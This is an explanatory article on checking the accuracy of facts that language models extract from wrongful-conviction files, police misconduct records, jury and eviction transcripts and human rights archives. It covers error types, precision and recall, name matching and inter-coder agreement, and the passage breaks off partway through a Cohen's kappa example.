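# Validating facts that language models extract from legal and human rights case files

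## How case files become data, and what depends on it

A case file is the set of documents about one arrest, complaint, prosecution, asylum claim or human rights violation. It can include police reports, witness statements, court transcripts, laboratory results and letters. Extraction turns passages from these documents into structured entries, such as a name, a date, a role or an allegation, which people can search, count and compare. Clerks, students and volunteers used to do this by hand. Since about 2023, some organisations have used large language models for this work. These are programs that take text and an instruction as input and produce text in response.

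Different users want different things from these models. Innocence projects, which work to free the wrongly convicted, search old files for officers, witnesses and contradictions between statements. The ABA Journal described a lawyer at the California Innocence Project using an AI tool to look for such contradictions. Police accountability databases let the public look up an officer's history, and *Resource spotlight* (Sawyer and Widra, 2026) describes one in California that uses generative AI to organise its records by date and type of case. Human rights statisticians look for patterns of violence in institutional records. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a US nonprofit that does statistics for truth commissions, courts and rights groups, worked on Guatemala's national police archive long before it took up American police files, as its director Megan Price recounts in *AI and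 what is true* (2024). Asylum offices summarise interview records for the officials who decide claims. Police and prosecutors search their own investigative files for connections between people and events.

All of them act on entries in a table, where a wrong entry looks just like a right one. What must they know about the errors before they rely on an extracted fact?

### The papers

HRDAG (2024) described two documents from a test on New Orleans wrongful conviction files. One is a five-page police report from 1988, written in neat cursive and scanned at a slant that cut off part of the left side of some pages. The other is a 185-page court exhibit, mostly typed, that mixes forms, narrative and dialogue without much order. By the fourth page, the text is so blurred that the reviewer could not read some of the words and suspected a scan of a scan. The exhibit appears to come from the case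 of Reginald Adams. According to ABA Journal's *Man is freed after 34 years in prison*, Adams left prison after the district attorney called the conduct of police and prosecutors "shameful".

Ibrahim, Dao and Shah (2024), in *Innocence Discovery Lab*, set out to index more than 300,000 pages from Innocence Project New Orleans and the National Registry of Exonerations. Many files were named wrongly or inconsistently, and some single documents ran past a thousand pages and contained several kinds of record. At two minutes a page, one person working full time would need about five years to read the collection. A Uruguayan microfilm archive, most of it from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, holds over three million pages, which would take some fifty years at the same pace. The reader must also record every name consistently, which takes longer than the reading.

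### One page, step by step

Here is an invented page of the kind these collections hold.

> SUPPLEMENTAL REPORT, 14 March 1991
>
> Det. R. Fontaine showed witness Darnell Price six photographs at 2140 hrs. Price selected no. 4. Price's employer, Paul Mercer, then drove him home.
>
> OTHER OFFICERS: Hollis 1147

Two police officers appear on it, Fontaine and Hollis, the second with a badge number and no rank. Mercer is a civilian.

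The first step is to scan the pages. A feeder can skip a sheet, and a crooked scan can cut off a margin. The Uruguayan microfilm was converted directly to black-and-white images, which lost the shades of grey and contain heavy noise and overlapping marks. No later step can restore a line missing from the scan, although a language model may produce made-up text in its place.

Text recognition then turns the picture into characters. Older programs (optical character recognition, or OCR) work from the shapes on the page and make almost no use of which words are likely, so their mistakes tend to be obvious. In the blurred exhibit, "Lynn Anderson" came out as "Ypas Anderson" and "Doug Gremillion" as "Doug Cremmillion". Layout errors do more damage than misspellings. The 1988 report has a box headed "Other Officers", and the software seems to have read that part of the form from the bottom right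 upwards, which put surnames in the middle of a sentence about a doctor in the emergency room. Each of the four models that HRDAG tried in 2024 found fewer than half of the officers in that report. Of the seven names that most or all of the models missed, five appeared only in the box, and Hollis is listed in a similar box.

Newer systems use vision-language models, which transcribe page images using what they have learned about language and make far fewer errors. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of system on 175 page images from the Uruguayan archive, using only models that run locally because the archive is sensitive. On the median page, the best model, Qwen 3.6, got 1.72% of characters wrong, against 11.86% for Tesseract, a widely used older program. But Qwen's average over all pages was 11.17%, because most pages came out nearly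 perfect and a few came out very badly. Some models skipped whole passages, and some wrote fluent words with no basis in the image. The second kind of failure hardly affects the character error rate. For example, replacing an accused person's six-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters changes who is accused but raises the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such models write what they expect instead of what is on the page. The test used perfectly legible pages in which the inner letters of some words had been scrambled, and counted how often each system restored the original word. The older programs never did, and neither did Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 59%. The words came from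 ordinary web text, so these figures are not error rates for surnames, but they show that the choice of model matters a great deal. An unusual surname one letter away from a common one is an obvious candidate for silent correction.

The next step is to decide which pages the language model will see. Ibrahim and colleagues trained an image classifier on page thumbnails to pick out police reports, transcripts and testimony by their appearance. They then filtered the text of each chosen document. The software cut it into overlapping passages of about 500 words, had a language model write an imaginary passage of the sort they wanted, full of officers and ranks, and kept the 20 real passages that most resembled it. The rest went into what auditors call the discard pile, the material a model sets aside as not relevant. This made sense in 2023, when models could take in only a limited amount of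 text at once. Ibrahim and Passmore (2024), in *Improving LLM-driven information extraction*, found that sending every page to the model separately worked better than filtering the pages or sending whole documents. Filtering is still tempting when the collection is large and the budget small. But if the invented report sits in the middle of 900 pages of correspondence, a filter may drop it, and then both Fontaine and Hollis will be missing from the extracted data.

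In the extraction step, the language model fills in the fields that become the columns of the table. The fields in the New Orleans instruction were each officer's name, the context of the mention and the officer's role. The model can leave a person out, and it can also replace odd-looking text with something more plausible. *Innocence Discovery Lab* prints a passage that mentions a "DeHarmen Cade" beside the model's answer, which has "DeHerman Cade". *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) gives a clearer example from a shop receipt. The printed date was 7/6/2016, the text recognition software produced "7/0z018", and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turned this into 7/02/2018. Anyone who saw the garbled string would have checked the receipt, but the model's answer looks like an ordinary date and gives no reason to. Some systems read the fields directly from the image, without a separate text recognition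 step, but they can still misread it. In *OCR or Not?* (2026), a part number ending in the letter I came back ending in the digit 1. A badge number could be misread the same way, and there would be no intermediate text in which to spot the error.

The model can also record as fact something that a passage only raises as a question. In an example from *Using large language models for structured information extraction* (Ibrahim and Shah, 2023), a lawyer asks a sergeant when, if ever, he took over a murder investigation, and the passage ends before he answers. The model recorded that he did take it over and called him the lead detective. The answer may have been in one of the other 19 passages the model received, but the published passage does not support the entry.

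Suppose that on the invented page the model gets Fontaine right, omits Hollis, and lists "Paul Mercer, detective".

The next step is record linkage, which means deciding which entries refer to the same person. "Detective Tom Jones", "Det. Jones" and "Jones" may be one man or three. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed grouping the mentions that probably belong together, pooling the details of rank and department in each group, and matching the group to an official record. Linkage can split one officer into two or merge two officers into one, and reducing the first error makes the second more likely. A rule loose enough to match "Cremmillion" to Gremillion may also merge James Dupuis with James Ducos, two crime laboratory photographers who worked on the same case and both appear in the blurred exhibit. If the state happens to employ a real Officer Paul Mercer, linkage will match the false entry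 from the invented page to him. The entry then acquires a badge number and an employment history, which make it look better supported.

Finally, somebody publishes the table or uses it. Suppose that Price's choice of photograph no. 4 sent a man to prison, and that Hollis has since drawn complaints in other cases for steering witnesses towards a suspect. A lawyer who searches for Hollis will find those other cases but not this one, because the name is missing from its record. The omission harms the prisoner, and neither he nor the lawyer has any way of noticing it. The added name harms Officer Mercer, who is now listed beside a doubtful identification in which he had no part. It may also harm the prisoner, if his lawyer names Mercer in a motion and the prosecution shows that Mercer was elsewhere.

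### Counting the mistakes

The entry for Mercer is a false positive, an entry the model gives that the document does not support. Hollis is a false negative, an entry the document supports that the model leaves out. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the model found. On the invented page, both are one half, because one of the model's two entries is correct and the model found one of the two officers.

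A larger example involves prevalence, which is how common the thing sought is in the whole collection. Suppose there are 1,000 pages, each naming one officer or none. The model may miss an officer's name, but any name it extracts from a page that has one is correct.

| | Pages with an officer | Pages without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports an officer | 88 (true positives) | 22 (false positives) | 110 |
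| Model reports none | 12 (false negatives) | 878 (true negatives) | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 88 out of 110, or 80%. Recall is 88 out of 100, or 88%. Prevalence is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The model handled 966 of the 1,000 pages correctly, but that figure is misleading because a program that reported no officers at all would handle 900 correctly.

The same model would be less precise on a collection where only 10 pages in 1,000 name an officer. If it still found 88% of those officers and still invented one on the same share of the other pages, it would report about 9 real officers and 24 false ones. Recall would stay the same, but precision would drop from 80% to about 27%. Precision measured on one set of files is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless we know how often the fact being extracted appears in each.

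### Why innocence work needs names across cases

A dishonest officer looks much like an honest one in a single case file. Len Davis, a New Orleans patrolman, ordered the murder of Kim Groves in 1994 after she filed a brutality complaint against him. Fairbanks (2024), in the *Atavist Magazine*, followed five prisoners who said that Davis had also helped send them to prison. Testimony at his trials in 1996 showed that he had covered up murders for drug dealers, yet the government announced no review of the homicide cases he had worked on. Three of the five, arrested as teenagers in August 1994, stayed in prison until a judge vacated their convictions in October 2022. According to the motion to free them, as reported in The Independent's *Three men have 1994 murder convictions vacated*, their jury had not known how Davis and his partner, the first officers on the scene, habitually behaved. The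 other two men got out under plea deals later that year.

Emily Maw, who ran the review for the district attorney, told Fairbanks that finding any further victims would be hard because Davis had answered countless calls and the records were patchy, with some lost to Hurricane Katrina. She said today's databases would make it much easier to see which cases an officer had affected. Even then, names would need careful matching, because they can differ between records without any language model being involved. The police record of the radio message in which Davis named a suspect reads "Pernell Maze", apparently for Bernell Mays, a name sometimes used by Bernell Juluke, one of the three teenagers. Another of the teenagers, who has gone by two names, is Sidney Hill in the magazine and Leroy Nelson in the newspaper.

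Innocence Project New Orleans, since renamed Innocence and Justice Louisiana, built the Louisiana Law Enforcement Accountability Database (LLEAD) to make that kind of search possible, and launched it in October 2022. Sawyer and Widra write that its original purpose was to identify possible wrongful convictions, help with clients' litigation, and show policing trends across the state. The need is acute in New Orleans. HRDAG's *How Structuring Data Unburies Critical Louisiana Police Misconduct Data* links 78% of wrongful convictions in Orleans Parish to a police officer's failure to share evidence favourable to the defence, more than double the national rate. Defence lawyers won't have the withheld evidence in their file, but they will usually have the officer's name, which can lead them to other cases in which the same thing happened.

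Most of the misconduct records existed only on paper. Some towns hear officers' disciplinary appeals at council meetings, so the two relevant paragraphs appear in the minutes among budget items and development plans. Ayyub Ibrahim, who gathered the records, complained in HRDAG's *Quantifying Police Misconduct in Louisiana* that some agencies took two years or more to send a two-page document. By late 2023 the LLEAD database held more than 40,000 allegations from 194 agencies in 48 of the state's 64 parishes, and by January 2026 it drew on over 600 agencies for records of all kinds. It is still incomplete. The Appeal reported that the state council that certifies police officers refused to hand over employment histories, and an officer with no entry may come from a place that sent no records.

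Ibrahim and Shah planned to extract officers' names from the wrongful conviction files of cases that had ended in exoneration, match them to LLEAD, and look there for the officers' partners and anyone accused alongside them. They would then compare the resulting list with the organisation's own records of possible wrongful convictions, in the hope of finding prisoners whose cases nobody had yet connected to those officers. They chose to favour recall because every later step depends on the extracted names. Matching against LLEAD would remove many false names, they reasoned, but they could not recover an officer whom the model had missed. The first half of that argument is weaker than the second, because the match removes a false name only if no officer in the database shares it. It would not remove Paul Mercer, for example, the employer who drove a witness home.

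## What counts as an extraction error

The table copies Paul Mercer's name correctly from the invented police report but wrongly labels him a "detective". A definition of extraction error has to cover this mistake as well as missing names and made-up ones. A workable definition is any difference between an entry in the table and the entry a careful reader would make from the same document, following the same written definition of the field.

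"The same document" means the original page. If checkers compared the table with the output of the text recognition software instead, they would never count a name that the software lost as missing. Checkers also need the written definition because some entries are neither right nor wrong without it. For example, HRDAG's New Orleans test counted a crime laboratory photographer as an officer because HRDAG had told its models to look for technicians and analysts as well as detectives. Another project could exclude photographers, and the same output would then contain more false positives.

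### Kinds of error

The invented page can illustrate seven kinds.

| Kind | On the page | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Hollis, badge 1147 | Nothing |
| Invention | No birth date for Fontaine | A birth date for Fontaine |
| Misreading | Badge 1147 | Badge 1141 |
| Wrong attribution | Price is a witness | Price is the suspect |
| Wrong category | Price looked at photographs | Price attended a live line-up |
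| Wrong linkage | Det. R. Fontaine | The personnel record of another R. Fontaine |
| Loss of status | Price selected photograph no. 4 | Price identified the culprit |

Invented facts get the most attention, and OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* has good examples. OpenSanctions runs a database of sanctioned people and companies and uses language models to read press releases about enforcement actions. In one case, the model made up a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship. In another, the article did not name the suspect and the model had instructions to leave out unnamed people, but it created a person with a placeholder for a name.

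The share of extraction errors that are invented answers depends on the model and the method. *ConstructCIE* (2026) sorted the errors that models made on construction accident reports and counted an answer as invented if it appeared nowhere in the report. Invented answers made up at most 3.7% of the Qwen models' errors. For Llama3.2-3B, a small model, they made up 87.4% of errors under one extraction strategy and 28.8% under another. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which turned hospital discharge summaries into structured data, the most common errors were omissions (231) and incorrect attributes (157).

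A simple program can catch many invented details by searching the document for the extracted words, but it can't catch wrong attribution, because those words do appear in the document. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested whether a language model could catch misplaced data. The researchers took data that people had extracted from ten publications, swapped the entries of two columns, swapped some rows, and asked the model to check the result. It noticed none of the 40 misplaced entries and cited page numbers in support of them. In police reports, identifying who did what can depend on a single letter. *Ontology for Policing* (2026) lists the abbreviations V, S and W, which commonly stand for victim, suspect and witness, among the things that make extraction less reliable.

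The boundaries between kinds of error are partly a matter of choice. *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025) had ChatGPT extract principles of law from 60 court judgments and counted 45 errors. Sixteen were items that were not principles of law, which are clearly wrong-category errors. The paper called the other 29 hallucinations, but that label included any quotation in which a changed word altered the meaning, which someone else might have called a misreading. Counts of each kind are comparable only between studies that define the kinds in the same way.

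Linkage errors often start as smaller errors. OpenSanctions found that its models sometimes dropped "junior" from a name, which looks harmless but can lead to the son's record being attached to the father.

The extraction error that is hardest to see in a table is loss of status, meaning whether a claim was alleged, denied or upheld. Suppose a complaint alleges that Hollis steered a witness, and a letter further on in the file records that investigators did not uphold it. Entering "steered a witness" in a column headed "misconduct" turns the allegation into a finding, even though the words come from the file. Dropping a "not" or a "denied" is a cruder form of the same error. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared three locally run models with expert readers on 49 ultrasound reports. The best model beat the experts at formatting dates and splitting up measurements,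 but the experts did better on fields that involved negation or clinical terms. Lawyers struggle with status too. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on the EU's data protection law for police, identifies distinguishing facts from opinions as one of the law's conceptual problems, along with sorting people into witnesses, suspects and victims.

### Faithful copies of false reports

All seven kinds of error are mismatches between the table and the paper, whether or not the paper is true. Suppose Price pointed to photograph no. 2, but Fontaine wrote down no. 4. Then "no. 4" is a correct extraction of a false report, and checking the table against the page will not reveal the lie.

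Innocence lawyers need the detective's false statement recorded exactly as he made it, so they can contrast it with Price's later testimony. If a model used the rest of the file to "correct" the photograph number, the entry would be true but would no longer contain the evidence of misconduct.

Most false records have more ordinary causes. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) used court data that clerks typed by hand during each hearing, and acknowledged that the dataset inherits the clerks' errors of transcription, attribution and classification. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) extracted the arrested person's race from American police reports, and warned that the label reflects what the report recorded and may differ from how the person identifies. A perfect extraction score on that field would not measure how often officers recorded the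 wrong race. A more accurate heading for the photograph column would be "photograph selected, according to Fontaine's report".

### Four dimensions of accuracy

Tarak Shah's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (HRDAG, 2025) divides accuracy into four dimensions. Completeness means the output includes all the relevant results, and relevance means it leaves out irrelevant material. Fidelity means it adds no information that isn't in the source. Interpretation means it classifies and summarises the material correctly.

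Omissions fall under completeness, inventions under fidelity, and wrong attribution, wrong category and loss of status mostly under interpretation. Relevance requires more than matching words, as Shah shows with the example of a search for pepper spray. California officers list pepper spray among their standard gear in nearly every incident report, so a keyword search returns many reports in which nobody used it. The four dimensions have no obvious place for wrong linkage, which can join two accurate entries into one false history, and they don't cover whether the source itself is true.

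An output can be accurate but incomplete. Kanwal, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Jurisdictional Variations?*, used GPT-4o to find where British statutes treat England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland differently. On one housing act, every snippet the model quoted matched the statute, and every territory it listed was mentioned in the section concerned. But it covered only 20 of the act's 35 relevant sections, which a line-by-line check of the output would not have revealed. On a second run it covered 32.

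### Why the models missed the officers

In October 2024, HRDAG compared two New Orleans documents and traced the models' omissions to their causes. Before looking at the results, the reviewer predicted that the models would do better on the neatly handwritten report than on the blurred exhibit, but they did much worse on it.

| Model | Exhibit: officers found, of 32 | Exhibit: false positives | Report: officers found, of 11 | Report: false positives |
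|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31 | 451 | 4 | 28 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28 | 204 | 5 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 58 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29 | 165 | 3 | 26 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date, but the causes of their errors still matter because they lie largely in the documents and the instructions. In the report, text recognition captured the surnames in the scrambled "Other Officers" box as "Cobb Blockett C34 White C3 Weaver C32", but the heading that identified them as officers ended up elsewhere in the output. The models did find White, probably because "Officer White" appears again in a later paragraph.

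Two other officers, Anderson and Prescott, appear in the narrative with full names and badge numbers. Three of the four models missed each of them. The instruction had told the models to identify police by their titles, and neither name has a title such as "Officer" in front of it in the narrative. In the exhibit, Detective Woodall's name comes at the end of a list of detectives on page 22. The software transcribed it correctly, but two models still left him out. HRDAG suggests that they may have missed him because his name came too long after the word "Detectives", or because it appeared only once in 185 pages.

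All of these count as omissions, whichever step caused them, but the remedies differ. Better page reading might recover Blockett, and a better instruction might recover Prescott, while recovering Woodall seems to require a better model or a second pass.

### What to count

The same output can have several error rates, depending on whether the checker counts mentions, people, documents or cases. In 19 New Orleans documents, Claude 3 Haiku found 212 of the 231 officers that HRDAG had listed (92%), but it found every officer in only 11 of the 19 documents (58%).

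Long documents widen the gap. If a model misses each mention with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, it will miss at least one of *n* mentions with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that misses 1% of mentions would miss at least one in about 40% of documents with 50 mentions. Real misses tend to cluster, as they did in the "Other Officers" box, so fewer documents contain a miss than the formula predicts.

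For some purposes, a single missed item makes the whole document a failure. Walia and colleagues built a tool, bc2, that removes names and signs of race from police reports so that California prosecutors can decide on charges without seeing that information. They tested it on 1,067 narratives and counted a narrative as a failure if bc2 missed a single item, even in 10,000 words. By that standard, 3.3% of narratives failed to meet the state's requirements. Microsoft Presidio, an older tool, left at least one name in 71.3% of them.

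A lawyer searching for an officer needs only one correct entry anywhere in the case. Haiku missed both Weaver and Quinton in the handwritten report, but found both names in a long transcript that probably belongs to the same case, since Officer Serio appears in both documents. Haiku therefore made two omissions if errors are counted by document, but possibly none if they are counted by case.

The choice of unit also determines which statistics can be calculated. The earlier 1,000-page example had true negatives because it counted pages, and a page can correctly yield nothing. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* points out that when the unit is an extracted item, a true negative would be an item correctly not extracted, which has no meaning. There is no sensible way to count all the names a model rightly didn't produce.

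### What counts as a match

Somebody also has to decide whether "Doug Cremmillion" is a correct answer for Doug Gremillion. HRDAG accepted a name if its Jaro-Winkler similarity to the listed name was above 0.80. This measure first computes

*s* = (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two names, *m* is the number of characters that match at nearby positions, and *t* is half the number of matched characters that are out of order. It then adds a bonus of 0.1 × *p* × (1 − *s*), where *p* is the number of identical opening characters, up to four.

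"James Dupuis" has 12 characters including the space, "James Ducos" has 11, and nine match in order. That gives *s* = 0.856, and the shared opening "Jame" raises the score to 0.91. So the rule treats the exhibit's two photographers as one man, and a model that named only Dupuis could get credit for both. Their surnames alone score 0.76, which keeps the two men separate. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because "Ypas Anderson", the garbled version of Lynn Anderson, scores only 0.81 against the correct name. Any threshold that accepts this true match will also accept the false one between Dupuis and Ducos.

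The rule for matching extracted answers to reference answers can affect scores more than the choice of model. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash extract brands, colours, sizes and materials from product listings. They scored the same answers with exact matching and with a looser rule that accepts "Fiji Natural Artesian Water" for "Fiji". The looser rule raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 12.1 percentage points for the first model and 10.9 for the second. Under that rule, the two models' scores differed by half a point.

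Fuzzy matching is often a fair way to judge extracted values. *Problem Solved?* (2025) examined 91 values from form-like documents that had failed exact matching but passed fuzzy matching, and about 98% were acceptable. But small spelling differences matter more in surnames than in product names such as water brands, because a few different letters can identify another person, so near matches on names need to be checked against the page.

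### Jury and eviction records

Shastri, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested extraction on records that people had already coded by hand for real audits in *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs*. The first set came from American Public Media, whose team of seven had spent almost a year documenting how Mississippi prosecutors removed Black people from juries. The researchers used transcripts of 15 to 400 pages from 50 of the trials. The second set was 105 Massachusetts eviction files from 2013, from which they first removed irrelevant pages. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo five times on each question, with no worked examples in the prompt.

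| Records | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | Names of the jurors chosen | 81.6% |
| Jury | Whether each side made a Batson challenge | 23.2% |
| Jury | Numbers of women and men chosen | 3.6% |
| Eviction | Zip code of the property | 95.8% |
| Eviction | How the case ended | 94.9% |
| Eviction | Type of landlord | 89.7% |
| Eviction | Type of settlement | 88.6% |
| Eviction | Whether the landlord had a lawyer | 71.0% |
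| Eviction | Whether the court issued an order to evict | 68.8% |

A Batson challenge is an objection that the other side removed a juror because of race or sex. The 23.2% also reflects the unit counted, because an answer was correct only if the model was right about both the defence and the prosecution. It was right about the defence in 68% of answers and about the prosecution in 46%. Tossing a coin for each side would have done about as well. The jury counts also had to be exactly right for both sexes, and the model's two counts were off by a combined average of about four people.

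The errors included several of the kinds above. When extracting the zip code, the model sometimes gave the one for the landlord's office, which is a wrong attribution. When extracting juror names, it left some out or gave identification numbers instead. It also had difficulty with transcripts of the final roll call when a lawyer misread a name and corrected it, or called the same person twice. Counting that person twice is a linkage error within a single page. For the eviction order, the difficulty was largely in identifying its status. Landlords file motions for such orders, and judges allow or deny them, often in a handwritten note in the margin. Some cases are dismissed even after an order is issued.

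Adding two worked examples to the input raised accuracy on juror names to 94.8% and on Batson challenges to 76.8%. When the model received only the roll call, it got every name right, which suggests that the length of the transcript had caused the omissions. Counting women and men remained hard. Accuracy rose to only 23.8% on the roll call alone, and to 34.0% with a GPT-3.5 model that the researchers had trained on roll call excerpts.

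Shastri and colleagues repeated part of the original audit with the model's figures. The true juries had on average 1.36 women for every man, and the model's had 1.22. In 11 of the 50 cases, the model's count changed which sex was in the majority. Doug Evans, the prosecutor whose conduct had prompted the audit, had the highest ratio of women to men in the true data but ranked fourth of ten in the model's. The trained model ranked him first, but it too reversed the majority in 11 cases. Current models would probably do better, but an auditor would still have to check whether the remaining errors change the ranking.

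### Hard cases

Ibrahim and Passmore chose officers' names for their test partly because it is clear whether the model identified a name correctly, got it wrong or missed it. That is true of most names, but some entries are hard to classify.

Suppose a black bar covers Detective Fontaine's name. A careful reader would record a detective whose name is withheld. *ExtractBench* (2026) allows for this by distinguishing fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly empty, and fields missing from the output. Leaving the detective out is an omission, since the page shows that he existed. Entering "unnamed individual" as his name is a harmful invention, because record linkage may then treat every unnamed individual in the collection as the same person. Filling in "Fontaine" because he signed the next page may be a good guess, but the redacted page does not support it.

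Contradictions are hard to record when a field has room for only one value. If the report puts the photographs at 2140 hrs and Price testifies that he saw them at seven, a careful reader enters both times, each with its page number. A table that keeps only one time loses the contradiction, which may be the most useful fact in the file. Models also make mistakes when looking for contradictions. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) analysed 300 errors that Gemma-4-31B made when comparing two accounts. In 21.7% the model missed a valid passage or pair, and in 13.3% it linked the wrong passages. A conflict that a model reports may therefore be two compatible statements about different evenings.

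Whether replacing a nickname with a full name is an error depends on how much of the file counts as evidence. If a witness blames "Red" and nothing else in the file identifies him, the only correct entry is "Red". If page 40 identifies Red as Darnell Price, "Darnell Price" is correct for the file as a whole but unsupported by the page where the witness blames Red. It is safest to record the name as written in one field and the identification in another, so that someone can check the identification without losing the original name.

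Inferences cause the most disagreement. Ibrahim and Shah quote a sentence in which Sergeant Ruiz "was mentioned as being involved in the joint investigation" of a burglary and a murder. They argue that simple pattern matching fails here because it cannot infer that Ruiz was a lead detective in the murder case. But the sentence only supports "took part in the investigation", and "lead detective" needs another passage. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* gave its clinical reviewers a separate label for ambiguous entries, and measured their agreement on clear errors without penalising differences in how readily they used that label. A reviewer could likewise label the Ruiz entry ambiguous if the field definition didn't specify what makes a detective the lead.

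## Who decides what the file says

People have to define "lead detective" and apply the definition to the passage about Sergeant Ruiz. Their decisions become the reference answers that a project uses to score its model. If they overlook a name or misjudge a sentence, a model loses marks for reading the page correctly and gains marks for making the same mistake.

Truth commissions faced this problem long before language models existed, because they had to turn thousands of testimonies into tables that would withstand hostile criticism.

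### Who did what to whom

*Making the Case* (Ball, Spirer and Spirer, 2000) gathers the experience of ten people who built databases of violations in El Salvador, Guatemala, Haiti and South Africa. Their common approach was to break each testimony down into who did what to whom. One testimony may describe several victims, each of whom suffered several violations by several perpetrators, and the database tables have to preserve those links.

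The book gives the example of a mother who said that armed men in green uniforms threatened to fire into her house, broke down the door, hit her son and drove him away in a truck. She was fairly sure that some of them came from the local police station. Officers there denied knowing anything, but a neighbour had heard from a cousin in the police that the son had been taken to a military detachment. The coders recorded four violations: a threat against the mother, and abuse of authority, illegal detention and disappearance against the son.

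The coder had to make several decisions to fill in those four rows, and another careful coder could have made some of them differently. One was whether the beating was serious enough to count as abuse of authority. The row for the disappearance gives the police station as the place, although the only report of the son's whereabouts put him at the detachment. The column heading "alleged perpetrator" makes clear that these are accusations, but the row doesn't distinguish what the mother saw from what the neighbour heard. A reader has to follow the reference number back to the testimony to find that out.

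A table's design can distort the data before anyone reads a testimony. Until 1996, the UN mission in Guatemala counted only one violation per victim in its reports. For statements taken after August 1996, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission recorded only one violation of each kind per victim, so its statistics probably undercount repeated abuse.

Projects also tend to settle their definitions late. Coding had been under way for several months before the South African commission clearly defined "severe ill treatment" and the Guatemalan commission defined "massacre". In Haiti, extortion emerged as one of the main abuses only after the coders had processed all the data, so they had to go back through every case. Reference answers for a model can go out of date in the same way. If a project changes its definition of a field, it has to recode those answers before scoring anything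 against them. Borrowing another project's answers is also risky because its definitions may differ. Ball and colleagues point out that two databases with different definitions are incompatible even if they run on the same software.

### Rules for a category

A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of defined categories. HRDAG's *Controlled vocabulary* requires that no violation fit two definitions and that every violation that could occur in the situation under study fit one. It also requires each definition to include the feature that sets its category apart, examples of how to apply it, and a rule for counting.

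Suppose a project team wants to record police officers who steered witnesses. The team has to define whether a leading question is enough or whether the officer must have pointed to a photograph. It also needs a counting rule to settle whether an officer who steered two witnesses in one afternoon counts once or twice. Without these rules, two coders could read the same transcript correctly and produce different totals.

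*On or Off the Record?* (Guberek and Hedstrom, 2017) quotes a rule of this kind for deaths, from the study of Guatemala's national police archive. Coders recorded a death whenever a document referred to a lifeless body, whatever the cause, and counted one act for each dead person mentioned. If two documents mentioned the same death, the coders counted it twice, so the totals are numbers of mentions, not of people killed.

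The coders also kept the police's own word if it was "homicidio" (homicide), "asesinato" (assassination) or "cadáver" (corpse), and used a general code for anything else. Guberek and Hedstrom later found that the police's choice of words changed under the three military regimes of 1978 to 1985, in a pattern consistent with efforts to conceal violence. The data would not have shown this if the coders had entered every case as "death". A project that uses a language model can likewise have the model copy the original wording into one field and put the category in another.

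### Testing the coders in Guatemala

The archive was discovered by chance in 2005 and held about 80 million pages. According to López, Vejarano and Price (2016), in *Una Mirada al Archivo Histórico de la Policía Nacional*, the team began with 13 coders, five data entry clerks, two process monitors and a local coordinator. They coded a random sample that grew to about 18,000 documents and later supported expert testimony in court. After a pilot study, the project trained its coders while sampling continued. Coders came and went over the next seven years (HRDAG, *The Art and Science of Coding AHPN Documents*, 2013), and the coding had to stay consistent no matter who did it.

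To check that it did, the project repeatedly measured inter-coder agreement, which is how closely people's results match when they code the same document separately. Carolina López describes the procedure in HRDAG's *IRR*. All the coders sat in one room and coded the same document at the same time. Each coded 10 to 15 documents, with three to five days between exercises.

Every coder laid an identical clear acetate grid over the page, lined up with its top left corner, with letters along one side and numbers along the other. When coders found a person or institution, they wrote down the grid position of the first letter of the name. If there was no name, they used the police unit or institution, and failing that, the first word that referred to the person. For "heavily armed men", they wrote down the position of the "m" in "men". These positions showed whether two coders who had each listed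 three people had found the same three. The team calculated agreement separately for each field, including the people in the document, the type of act and who took part in it.

The project measured agreement by dividing the number of pairs of coders who agreed by the number of possible pairs. Twelve coders make 66 pairs. If 11 of them record a death and one does not, 55 pairs agree, which is 83%. If 10 record it and two do not, 46 pairs agree, which is 70%. The project set its threshold at 75%, and Guberek and Hedstrom report that all the classifications of death met it.

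The tests also improved the vocabulary. When coders disagreed, the team looked for the unclear rule behind the disagreement and refined the boundary between the categories. López writes that mistakes are "not so terrible" if coders make them consistently, since the team can then correct the interpretation. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and an agreement test won't reveal it, because if all 12 coders misunderstand a police abbreviation in the same way, they will agree perfectly.

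The 75% threshold is also less demanding than it sounds for anything rare. Suppose an act appears in 8% of documents, and two coders each tick the box for a random 8% of the documents without reading them. They will agree on about 85% of the documents, because both will usually leave the box empty.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 complaint narratives and record whether each one alleges a sexual assault.

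| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

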